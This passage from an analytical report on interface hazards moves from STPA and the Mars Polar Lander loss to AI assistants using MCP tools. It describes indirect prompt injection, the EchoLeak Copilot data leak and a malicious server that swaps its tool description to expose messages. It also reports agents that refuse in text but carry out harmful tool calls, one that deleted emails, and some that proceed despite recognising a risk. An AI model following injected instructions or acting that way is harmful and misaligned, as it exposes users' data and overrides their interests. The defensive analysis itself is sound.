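| The controller does not give a needed command | The computer sends no command after touchdown | Thrust tips the lander over |
| The controller gives an unsafe command | The computer sends the command above the surface | The lander falls |
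| The controller gives a command too early or too late | The command comes more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown | The lander may tip over |
| The controller stops a command too soon or continues it too long | The command ends before every engine valve has closed | An engine may keep firing, if its valve needs a continuous signal |

In step 4, the analysts identify loss scenarios by asking why each unsafe action might happen. The computer could send the shutdown command while the lander was still in the air if its process model wrongly showed that it had landed. A stuck sensor, electrical interference, or leg movement could produce a false touchdown signal, or the software could keep an old reading. The probable loss sequence combines leg movement with the software keeping an old reading, and doesn't require any part to break.

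The second and third rows of the table also conflict, because requiring more readings in a row would reject longer false signals but delay the response to a real touchdown. A 33-millisecond signal, the longest average in the leg tests, can cover at most four readings. A rule requiring five would reject it but could take up to 50 milliseconds to confirm a landing, which was the entire time allowed. Clearing the indicator at 40 metres avoided this conflict.

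The control structure can also include people. Systems engineers control a design by issuing requirements, and test results are part of their feedback. The review board suggested that the leg test results either did not reach the systems and software engineers in time or reached someone who assumed that the 40-metre rule had solved the problem, but it could not determine which. In either case, the engineers' understanding of the software was wrong, just as the software's record of the lander was.

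### Errors in the Voyager and Galileo software

One accident cannot show how common such problems are. In 1993 Robyn Lutz, a software researcher at JPL, published a study of errors that testers found in the software of two other spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo, during integration and system testing. According to *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), an online summary of her paper, 87 errors in Voyager and 122 in Galileo counted as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

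Lutz found that these safety-related errors arose mainly because the written requirements differed from what the system needed to work correctly, and because people misunderstood the software's interface with the rest of the spacecraft. The lander's touchdown code had both problems, six years after her paper appeared.

Her study is better evidence about frequency than the silo explosions or the Europa flights, because she classified a whole set of errors by cause. But it covers only two spacecraft from one laboratory. It also counts errors that testers caught before they did any harm, so it cannot show how many losses begin at interfaces. Supporting Leveson's broader claim that the software works exactly as specified in most software-related accidents would require a similar count of accidents.

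### Probabilities, completeness and fault trees

STPA does not calculate how likely a loss is, and many engineers and managers want a number. Leveson replies that engineers should remove a design error instead of estimating its probability. This is convincing for a missing line of code, but less so for hazards that nobody can remove. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the lander's target area lay in a crater with slopes that could be too steep for a landing. The board also cited a chance of about 1 per cent that the discarded parachute and shell came down close enough to strike or cover the lander. People choosing a landing site need figures like these. A project with little money also needs a way to decide which hazards to deal with first, and STPA leaves that to judgement.

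Another weakness is that an STPA study is only as complete as its analysts make it. The four types of unsafe action prompt them to consider a shutdown in the air, but don't reveal that unfolding legs set off the sensors. To learn that, they would have had to ask the sensor engineer, who was missing from the code review. Thomas's own list of possible causes includes a note that it is not meant to be complete, and he recommends about 40 hours of practical training. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps, though filling those gaps still requires the right knowledge.

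A fault tree can include an interaction once somebody thinks of it. Thomas argues that the thinking behind fault trees defines events as faults and leaves out intended behaviour. But the Minuteman trees had a symbol for normal events, so the limitation is mainly in what the method encourages analysts to look for.

Mars Polar Lander provides good evidence for the value of fault trees. After the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, JPL formed a team of more than 50 senior experts, who drew up a fault tree for the lander's descent. The tree included a false touchdown signal that would stop the engines. The experts did not pursue this possibility because Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing had satisfied them. They finished their report two days before the landing.

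After the loss, another fault tree led engineers to a second software problem. The software was supposed to switch to a backup radio receiver if the lander received no commands for 24 hours. But it restarted the count whenever the lander woke from sleep, and the lander never stayed awake that long, so this rule could never have triggered the switch. The fault tree had helped to find an interaction between a timer and a sleep schedule, though many people associate the method with broken parts.

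The 50 experts identified the right hazard but accepted an account of how the software was meant to work. A team using a better method, such as STPA, would have reached the same conclusion if it had accepted the same account. To find the fault, somebody had to read the code closely or run a test with a brief signal.

### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in all of the many evaluations comparing STPA with fault trees, FMECA and other established methods, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found. They say it also found many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed, and that STPA took much less time and money.

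These are strong claims from the people who developed and teach the method, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at their own workshops for details. A larger number of scenarios is also hard to interpret, because one team may describe as five scenarios what another describes as one. A long list helps only if it leads to design changes. The skill of the two teams and the time spent on training would also affect any comparison.

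Leveson and Thomas mention a more persuasive kind of test, in which analysts studied a system without being told about an accident it had already had. They write that in some of these cases only STPA found the cause. Such a test removes the advantage of hindsight. Any later analysis of Mars Polar Lander, including the one above, has that advantage, because anyone who knows about the false signal can easily place it in a control loop. Analysts using a fault tree identified the hazard before the landing, and no comparable STPA study existed.

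### Perrow and normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a broader objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984), years before STPA existed. He argued that some systems will have accidents however carefully people analyse and operate them. Their parts interact in complex ways that nobody expects, and they are tightly coupled, so one event quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow called such accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they follow from how the system is built. He also warned that safety devices can create new interactions.

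The lander fits this description well. It crashed only about two seconds after the shutdown. Two precautions made the loss more likely. The lander read its sensors early to avoid a problem from previous missions, and it had three of them in case one failed.

Leveson would answer that the fault came from poor systems engineering and could have been found. The people who tested the legs had seen the signal, and the repair took one line of code. But Perrow predicts that a sufficiently complex system will contain more such interactions than its designers can find in time, and his argument does not depend on any particular accident being unavoidable. The review board did find several other weaknesses in the landing software, including a way for the radar to register the discarded heat shield as the ground.

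The lander's loss cannot settle this disagreement, because its engineers never had the staff or time for a thorough analysis. But Perrow's argument gives designers a reason to remove interactions where they can, even if they trust their analysis. In hindsight, the board thought it would have been better not to read the touchdown sensors until the lander had descended to 40 metres. The legs would have stopped moving by then, and the programmers would not have needed to know what the sensors did when the legs unfolded.

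## AI assistants connected to outside tools

The engineers of Mars Polar Lander could list every sensor that sent signals to its computer, but the developers of an AI assistant often don't know which tools its users will connect. Those tools return text that can contain almost anything, so the assistant may follow a stranger's instructions as if its user had written them.

### One tool call from start to finish

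Many assistants reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and later gave to a fund under the Linux Foundation. According to TechInformed, its adopters include ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's software kits at more than 400 million a month.

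In MCP, the host is the application that the user opens, the client is a connector inside it, and a server is a program that offers tools. The host and client belong to the scaffold. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, uses a weather lookup as its example.

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns a list with each tool's name, description and input format. The weather tool needs a city or postal code.
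2. The user asks about the weather in New York, and the scaffold passes the question to the model together with the list.
3. The model selects the weather tool and writes "New York" as its input.
4. The client sends this selection to the server as a structured message.
5. The server runs the tool and returns a short text: 72 degrees Fahrenheit, partly cloudy.
6. The scaffold adds the text to the model's input. The model then answers the user or calls another tool.

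One request can set off many tool calls. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes an assistant that plans a trip abroad from a prompt of a few words. The assistant works out where the user is, finds the nearest international airport, looks up visa rules and recommends flights.

Different organisations often build the parts, and each depends on assumptions about the others.

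| Part | Typical builder | What the builder may assume |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An AI company | Tool descriptions are accurate, and the scaffold shows which text came from the user |
| Scaffold | The same company, or a software firm that pays to use the model | The model will choose suitable tools, and servers will do what they advertise |
| Server | The owner of the service, or an independent programmer | The scaffold will ask the user before a risky call |
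| Text that the tool returns | Anyone who can send an email or edit a web page | Nothing |

The model also carries information between calls. MCP's July 2026 version dropped the sessions that had linked one request to the next. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a server managing a shopping basket return an identifier, which the model must then copy into each later call.

### Instructions and data in the same text

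The designer of a missile connector can put commands and measurements on separate pins, and can shape a plug to fit only one socket. A language model receives the user's question, the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the tool results in one long input, with no physical separation between them. Messages usually carry a label for the sender's role, but only training makes the model treat them differently according to that label.

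Prompt injection occurs when an AI system follows text in the data it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. An attacker can put such text in an email, a web page or a calendar entry without having access to the assistant. Many sources call this indirect prompt injection, and use "direct" for a user's own attempts to override the developer's rules.

The danger depends on what else the assistant can do. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. None of these is a defect, and a useful office assistant may need all three. In a post on how servers describe their tools, Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that an email search tool is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. Similarly, an engineer could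 not judge whether Leveson's spacecraft valve was safe without knowing what it was connected to.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and files. An outsider could send one email that caused Copilot to disclose private data it had gathered for an employee, even if the employee clicked nothing. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June under the name EchoLeak.

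Aim Labs blamed the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw on a design common to assistants that look up documents and add them to the model's input, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' argument that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Microsoft classified the flaw as "AI command injection" and rated it critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. It said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

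The email system had delivered an email, and Copilot had permission to read both that email and the private data. This looks like an interface hazard between outside text and inside data. However, *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, found that the attack also got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injections and a safeguard on links. Because some protective parts failed, EchoLeak is a less clear example than Mercury-Redstone 1.

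Microsoft ran the whole service and could repair it for every customer at once. If a user combines an assistant from one company with servers from three others, probably none of the four companies can repair the combined system that way.

### What the Model Context Protocol settles

MCP standardises the form of the exchange. It leaves most questions of meaning, authority and trust to the companies and users on either side.

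| Matter | What MCP fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The message format, the tool's name and its inputs | Whether the user wanted this action |
| Result | Servers that publish an output format must keep to it | Whether the content is true, or contains instructions |
| Description of a tool | Standard fields, including optional risk labels | Whether the description is accurate |
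| Approval | A recommendation that a person can refuse any call | When to ask, and whether the user understands |
| Access | An optional method of authorisation | Who may read or change which data |

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, "must" is binding only in capital letters. The overview uses a lower-case "must" when it says that hosts need the user's consent before invoking a tool. The page on tools uses a capitalised "SHOULD" for human approval, which makes it a recommendation. The overview also says that MCP cannot enforce its security principles "at the protocol level".

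A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the label may be deliberately false. A client must therefore treat these labels as untrusted unless it trusts the server. The project's maintainers call the labels hints and recommend network controls or a sandbox for anything that must be guaranteed.

Even an accurate description can go out of date. The NSA warns that a server can often change what it does after a user has approved it, without triggering a new review. In one demonstration, researchers connected an assistant to a malicious server and a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation but replaced it after its second use, and the assistant then exposed the user's messages.

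Names can also collide. Two servers may each offer a tool called "search", and MCP recommends but does not require that clients tell them apart, for example by prefixing the tool's name with a server identifier. The server's own name is not a reliable identifier, because two servers may share one. The NSA reports that attackers have used such collisions to get their own code loaded. Cooper's technician had a similar problem in 1961 with two identical receptacles side by side.

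An interface control document is more specific than MCP, because two known parties negotiate it for one connection. MCP is closer to a standard plug shape. A standard like that would have prevented ELDO's mismatched connecting rings but would not have helped the German team understand Marconi's guidance units.

The more general approach avoids a large number of separate agreements. If 20 applications each had to negotiate one with 50 tools, they would need 1,000 documents. With a common standard, the 70 developers each follow the same rules once. But users can then combine tools whose developers never considered each other's work. The MCP project acknowledges that the risk depends on the whole session, not on any single server. In March 2026 it had five open proposals for new labels or related features, several of them meant to help clients recognise dangerous combinations.

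The NSA published its guidance in May 2026, and Anthropic says the July version has stronger authorisation. Stronger authorisation may address some of the agency's criticisms about access, but it does not help a client determine whether an instruction in a tool result is safe to follow.

### A hazard analysis of a calendar assistant

Connected tools can also cause harm without an attack. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) apply STPA to an assistant that resolves calendar conflicts, with tools to list events, change them and send emails. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The assistant offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The email about the change then reveals the medical appointment to colleagues.

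All three tools worked. Whether the model failed is debatable, because its instructions may never have told it which details were private.

The researchers adapt STPA's early steps to find hazards like this. They list the people affected, what each person values and the loss that would result if the assistant violated that value. The user could lose privacy, and other people invited to an event could miss a change because they heard about it late. The researchers then ask what behaviour could cause each loss. Besides leaking details, the assistant might move an important meeting or delete an event. They develop two requirements in full and turn each into a rule that software can check.

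| Requirement | Checkable rule |
|---|---|
| Notices contain only essential event details and no private information, unless the user authorises it | Event details are private to anyone not invited, as is anything derived from them; no email may contain data private to its recipient |
| Everyone else invited hears promptly about a change | One email to each of them must directly follow every change |

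Bob was not invited to the medical appointment, so under the first rule its title and any sentence based on it are private from him. He was invited to the meeting, so the assistant may send him the new time.

Doshi and colleagues want a separate program to check every tool call before it runs, because a model might follow a written requirement only most of the time. The program could block, require or allow a call, or ask the user. It needs information on which data is private and which tools send data outside. MCP's optional hints are too weak for this, so the researchers propose compulsory labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output.

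The two requirements can conflict. The strictest policy discussed would block all emails once the assistant has listed the calendar's events. But the assistant presumably has to list events to find a clash, so this policy would also block the notices needed to meet the second requirement. Less drastic options include hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes an email and allowing only approved templates.

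So far the researchers have tested a formal model of the design in Alloy, a language for describing systems and searching for sequences that break a rule. Without the policies, the search quickly found a sequence in which private data reached an outside email address. With them, it found no violation in any sequence up to a set length, and it still found useful sequences, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the invitees.

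This test used no language model or real calendar. The researchers had only planned the program that intercepts calls and the measurements of how many risky interactions it would catch and how often it would interrupt users. The result also depends on correct labels, which a careless or dishonest server might not supply. The researchers chose an assistant with one narrow job because they think it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one.

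Their use of STPA was also brief. They present no control structure, do not work through the four types of unsafe command, and do not compare STPA with another method. The example shows that engineers can turn a hazard between tools into an enforceable rule, but it is weak evidence that STPA finds more such hazards than other methods would.

### Measured success rates

Several tests in 2026 measured how often prompt injection works, but under very different conditions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 464 participants, 41 scenarios and 13 models, most of them from 2025. Gray Swan, a security company, ran it with support from AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. Attackers had to make an assistant take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide this from the user. They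 succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts (about 3.2 per cent), and no model resisted every attack.

The attackers could read the conversation and knew which action to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. This seems too confident, because OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios in a copy of the same competition, compared with 13 per cent for human attackers.

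Newer figures come mainly from system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about their models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which compares several companies' models on a Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that card's browsing result. The OpenAI figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

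| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public competition | 8.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition | 0.5% of attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | 16.5% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% in one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's test of 129 browser scenarios | None |
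| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 3.77% on average |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 0.21% on average |

OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker and tested it with attacks from the same research programme, so the test result may not carry over to attackers who take a different approach.

More attempts help the attacker, though less than simple multiplication suggests. If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

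1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 3.0 per cent

Anthropic measured 2.0 per cent. The gap between the measured rate and the rate expected if attempts were independent was much wider for Opus 4.5 in an earlier Gray Swan test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time and 100 attempts 63 per cent, whereas 100 independent attempts would have succeeded 99 per cent of the time. Some scenarios apparently resist almost every attempt and others fail early, so a low average can hide a weakness that an attacker can find and reuse.

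### Would better training solve it?

These numbers support the view that prompt injection is a weakness of the model. OpenAI's figures imply an 18-fold improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, which the company credits to training against simulated attacks. Prompt injection would fail against a model that always distinguished legitimate instructions from injected ones, even if every tool and permission stayed the same. AI companies intend their models to ignore injected instructions, so a model that follows one has arguably failed in the ordinary engineering sense.

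The same model can be much more vulnerable to prompt injection in one system than in another. According to VentureBeat's report on the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, injection never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical screen, 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt without safeguards, and 57.1 per cent with them. With Opus 4.8 in a browser, safeguards cut the success rate per attempt from 31.5 to 0.5 per cent, according to a later VentureBeat report. Model training alone can't explain these differences, although the coding and screen tests may also have differed in difficulty.

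A specification for the model alone is hard to write. A rule to ignore every instruction in a tool result would break normal use. MCP's example of an error message states that a departure date must be in the future, so that the model can correct the date and try again. A user may also ask an assistant to deal with the requests in an inbox, and the assistant should then act on instructions in those emails. Whether it should obey a particular instruction depends on who sent it and what the user has authorised, and the text may not contain that information.

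A second model that checks the first would help, but the two might share a weakness. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. If the two models do share a weakness, multiplying their failure rates would understate the chance that both fail, as it did for the two Minuteman signals that shared a cable.

In December 2025, before Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Progress since then weakens any claim that training can't do much more. But if the 0.2 per cent success rate in tests held in real use, an attacker who sent one email to each of 10,000 assistants would still expect about 20 successes. The damage would depend on what those 20 assistants could access.

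Prompt injection is best seen as a model weakness that becomes an interface hazard when the model has access to private data and a way to send it out. The jammed lift at Walker site 2 was similar. A more reliable lift would have prevented the accident, but the loss of the silo depended on what surrounded the lift. The calendar leak is more purely an interface hazard, and training a model to resist attackers would not prevent it.

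Engineers can also limit the damage with controls outside the model. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed FIDES, a system that tracks where information came from and blocks forbidden flows. A scaffold could likewise require approval for every outgoing message once the model has read text from outside. Such controls require knowledge of both sides of the interface. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, points out that an ordinary firewall cannot interpret a message's intent, while a filter on the model cannot determine what a tool call will do.

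These restrictions make an assistant less useful, and people who are frequently asked for approval learn to click "yes" without reading. The MCP project reports that many developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead.

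## One AI model in different scaffolds

In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a best score of 62.7 per cent on a set of games in one scaffold and 99.9 per cent on the same games in another. If a scaffold can change a model's score that much, it may also change how safely the model behaves.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

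ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two scaffolds differed. The Standard harness is minimal by design and treats every company's models alike. In this harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (compaction).

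| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is still about 36 points. Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the other.

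OpenAI had described the problem in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so Sol had to work out each game again every turn. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the same conclusion.

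The harness and the models each worked as intended. ARC Prize had made its harness generic so that it could compare models on equal terms, and OpenAI had trained the models to rely on a memory that the harness did not supply. This is a mismatch at an interface, although the only loss was a low score. That score also misled readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage had set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for Sol, which came from the Standard harness.

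These scores measure capability, not safety, but they matter to safety indirectly. A tester who uses an unsuitable scaffold to check for a dangerous ability may wrongly conclude that the model lacks it.

### Safety scores with and without a scaffold

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. The questions tested for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

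In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may revise it. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each in a separate call and combines the answers. The last three columns of the table give the change in percentage points.

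| Model | Safe answers when asked directly | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy questions) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
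| All answers | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Gringras decided beforehand to treat an average change within two points as negligible, so ReAct and the critic count as null results. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 answers (1 ÷ 0.073 ≈ 14).

Much of that loss seems to have come from information that went missing between calls. Most of the questions were multiple choice. In a sample of map-reduce runs, half of the original questions contained markers for answer options, but only 8 of the 423 calls that answered the smaller questions did. The last call received the full question again and had to choose an option based on answers written without the options.

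Gringras then put the options back into every call. Out of 200 questions, Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored. The share of the loss that it recovered was

(186 − 157) ÷ (189 − 157) ≈ 91 per cent

The same change recovered 40 per cent of the loss for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which may itself have affected the results.

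The system could give a worse answer even if each call followed its prompt. Mars Polar Lander's software specification had likewise lost half of a requirement. Gringras treats part of the loss as a measurement problem, because a model that can't see the options is answering a different question. That is reasonable, and few users ask multiple-choice questions. But a scaffold can lose a user's instruction in the same way. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an agent deleted hundreds of emails after its scaffold compressed the conversation and dropped its safety instructions. The compaction that helped the models remember their games is therefore risky if the shortened history leaves out a prohibition.

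Averages can also hide large changes. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The critic did little harm on average, but it cut accuracy from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent on bias questions where the passage contained the answer. It probably pushed models towards answering "unknown", which is correct only when the passage doesn't contain the answer.

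The type of scaffold accounted for 0.5 per cent of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1 per cent. This counts against the general claim that scaffolds make models unsafe. It is a weaker argument against testing each combination, because effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. Gringras also used Opus 4.6 to build much of the test software, and without that model's results the map-reduce loss shrinks to 5.6 points. The study scored answers to questions rather than an agent's actions, which can do more damage.

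### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model that refuses a request in conversation may carry it out when it has tools. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Llama 3.1 8B the same harmful requests in both settings. It refused 58 per cent of them as a chatbot and 3 per cent as an agent.

To find the cause, the researchers added the parts of an agent's input one at a time and measured how well a refusal-linked pattern in the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

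| Input to Llama 3.1 8B | Separation |
|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.927 |
| With a description of the agent's role | 0.933 |
| With instructions for using tools as well | 0.891 |
| With tool descriptions as well | 0.740 |
| Same, with the tool descriptions rewritten as plain text | 0.885 |
| Same, with the original format but invented words | 0.776 |

The last two rows show that the format of the descriptions mattered more than their meaning. Tool descriptions are usually written in a structured, machine-readable format. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches a model to treat this format as a cue to act, which weakens what it learned about refusing. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

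Their remedy leaves the model unchanged. The scaffold first prompts the model to assess the request with the tools described in plain text, and supplies the structured tool descriptions only if the request seems safe. Across four models, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8 to 70.6 per cent, and the success rate of prompt injections fell from 25.6 to 2.5 per cent.

The gap between words and actions also appears in other models. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares five models on 384 matched harmful requests each. Between 11 and 54 per cent of the requests that a model had refused in conversation led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) counts 219 cases across six models in which the model refused in its text but carried out the forbidden action through a tool call, even though the prompts stressed safety.

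An engineer could call these model failures, since a developer presumably wants a model to refuse in both settings. But a test of the model in conversation would not have revealed them.

A scaffold can also make a model safer. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks in a plain agent set-up, which had no refusal mechanism. With a separate safety step and refusal as one of the available actions, they refused more than 90 per cent of harmful tasks and still completed most harmless ones. The lack of refusals in the plain set-up was therefore due to the scaffold at least as much as to the models.

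### The same model in different products

Released coding agents provide a more realistic test because each comes with its own prompts, tools and ways of managing memory. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 models in up to five scaffolds, for a total of 86,496 trials. Each of its 212 risky tasks was paired with a harmless one, to show whether an agent avoided harm through caution or because it couldn't do the work. Programs checked files, databases and server records to determine whether harm had occurred.

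Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code completed 92.0 per cent of the harmless twin tasks but caused harm on 20.9 per cent of the eligible risky tasks. Scaffold choice affected safety more for stronger models, while weaker models were vulnerable in every scaffold. Agents sometimes explicitly recognised a risk and went ahead anyway.

No scaffold is safest in every respect. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) compares companies' own scaffolds with OpenClaw, an independent one. GPT-5.4 completed more work in OpenAI's Codex than in OpenClaw but scored lower on safety, because it took many more actions. Claude Code did better than OpenClaw on both work completed and safety. Among seven set-ups in *HarnessSafe* (2026), Codex had the highest overall safety score but the lowest score for handling risky skill files, the add-on instructions that teach an agent a task.

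Li and colleagues tested six models in four scaffolds on simulated email, calendar, chat and document services. With full instructions, agents took unsafe actions in 7 to 33 per cent of trials. In OpenClaw, the five best models succeeded at similar rates, between 53 and 63 per cent, but their rates of unsafe action ranged from 7 to 23 per cent and were not consistently related to their success rates.

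These results support testing the model and scaffold together. They don't show that any particular loss was an interface hazard, because a released scaffold differs from other scaffolds in dozens of ways and a benchmark score doesn't identify which differences mattered.

### Failures between agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents, and each handover creates another interface. Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified the failures of such systems in the widely used Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). In an early version, described in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), expert annotators studied five systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. The later dataset contains 1,642 records of runs from seven systems. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled these records, so the large-scale counts depend on a model's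 judgement, even though people defined the categories.

MAST has three groups of failures: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and faulty checking of the result. *ToMAS* (2026) explains the second as agents failing to keep track of one another's roles, knowledge or intentions.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts that group at 32.3 per cent of failures, in runs that it describes as its own. The figure overstates how many failures occurred between agents. Its largest item, at 13.2 per cent, is an agent acting against its own stated reasoning, which needs only one agent. Another 7.4 per cent is an agent drifting away from its task. Without these two, the remainder is

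32.3 − 13.2 − 7.4 = 11.7 per cent

and consists of agents that restarted a conversation, failed to ask for clarification, withheld information or ignored what another agent had told them. On the other hand, some failures in the other two groups could also involve a handover, such as an agent losing the history of a conversation. As with Cooper's missile malfunctions, the categories do not match the question of how many faults arise at interfaces.

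Later work has extended the taxonomy more than it has tested it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to three forecasting failures. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. The third did not fit any single category well. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a new classification based only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often poor communication leads to wrong answers. Neither paper repeats the original count with newer models.

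According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove every kind of failure. This is plausible when an agent lacks information that no model can reliably guess, but less certain when it ignores other agents or stops too early, since training could improve both. Most of the recorded failures were failures to finish a task, and few would have harmed anyone.

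### Faults in released products

Anthropic has twice published detailed explanations of why its products got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026. The first three rows of the table are from 2025.

| Change | What it met | Why tests missed it | Time until the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
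| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs (5 August) | A routine change in how the company spread its traffic (29 August) | Few requests at first, and the model often recovered from single mistakes | 30 days, longer on some platforms |
| Wrong setting on some servers (25 August) | A speed optimisation in text generation | No test for unexpected characters; Anthropic added one later | 8 days |
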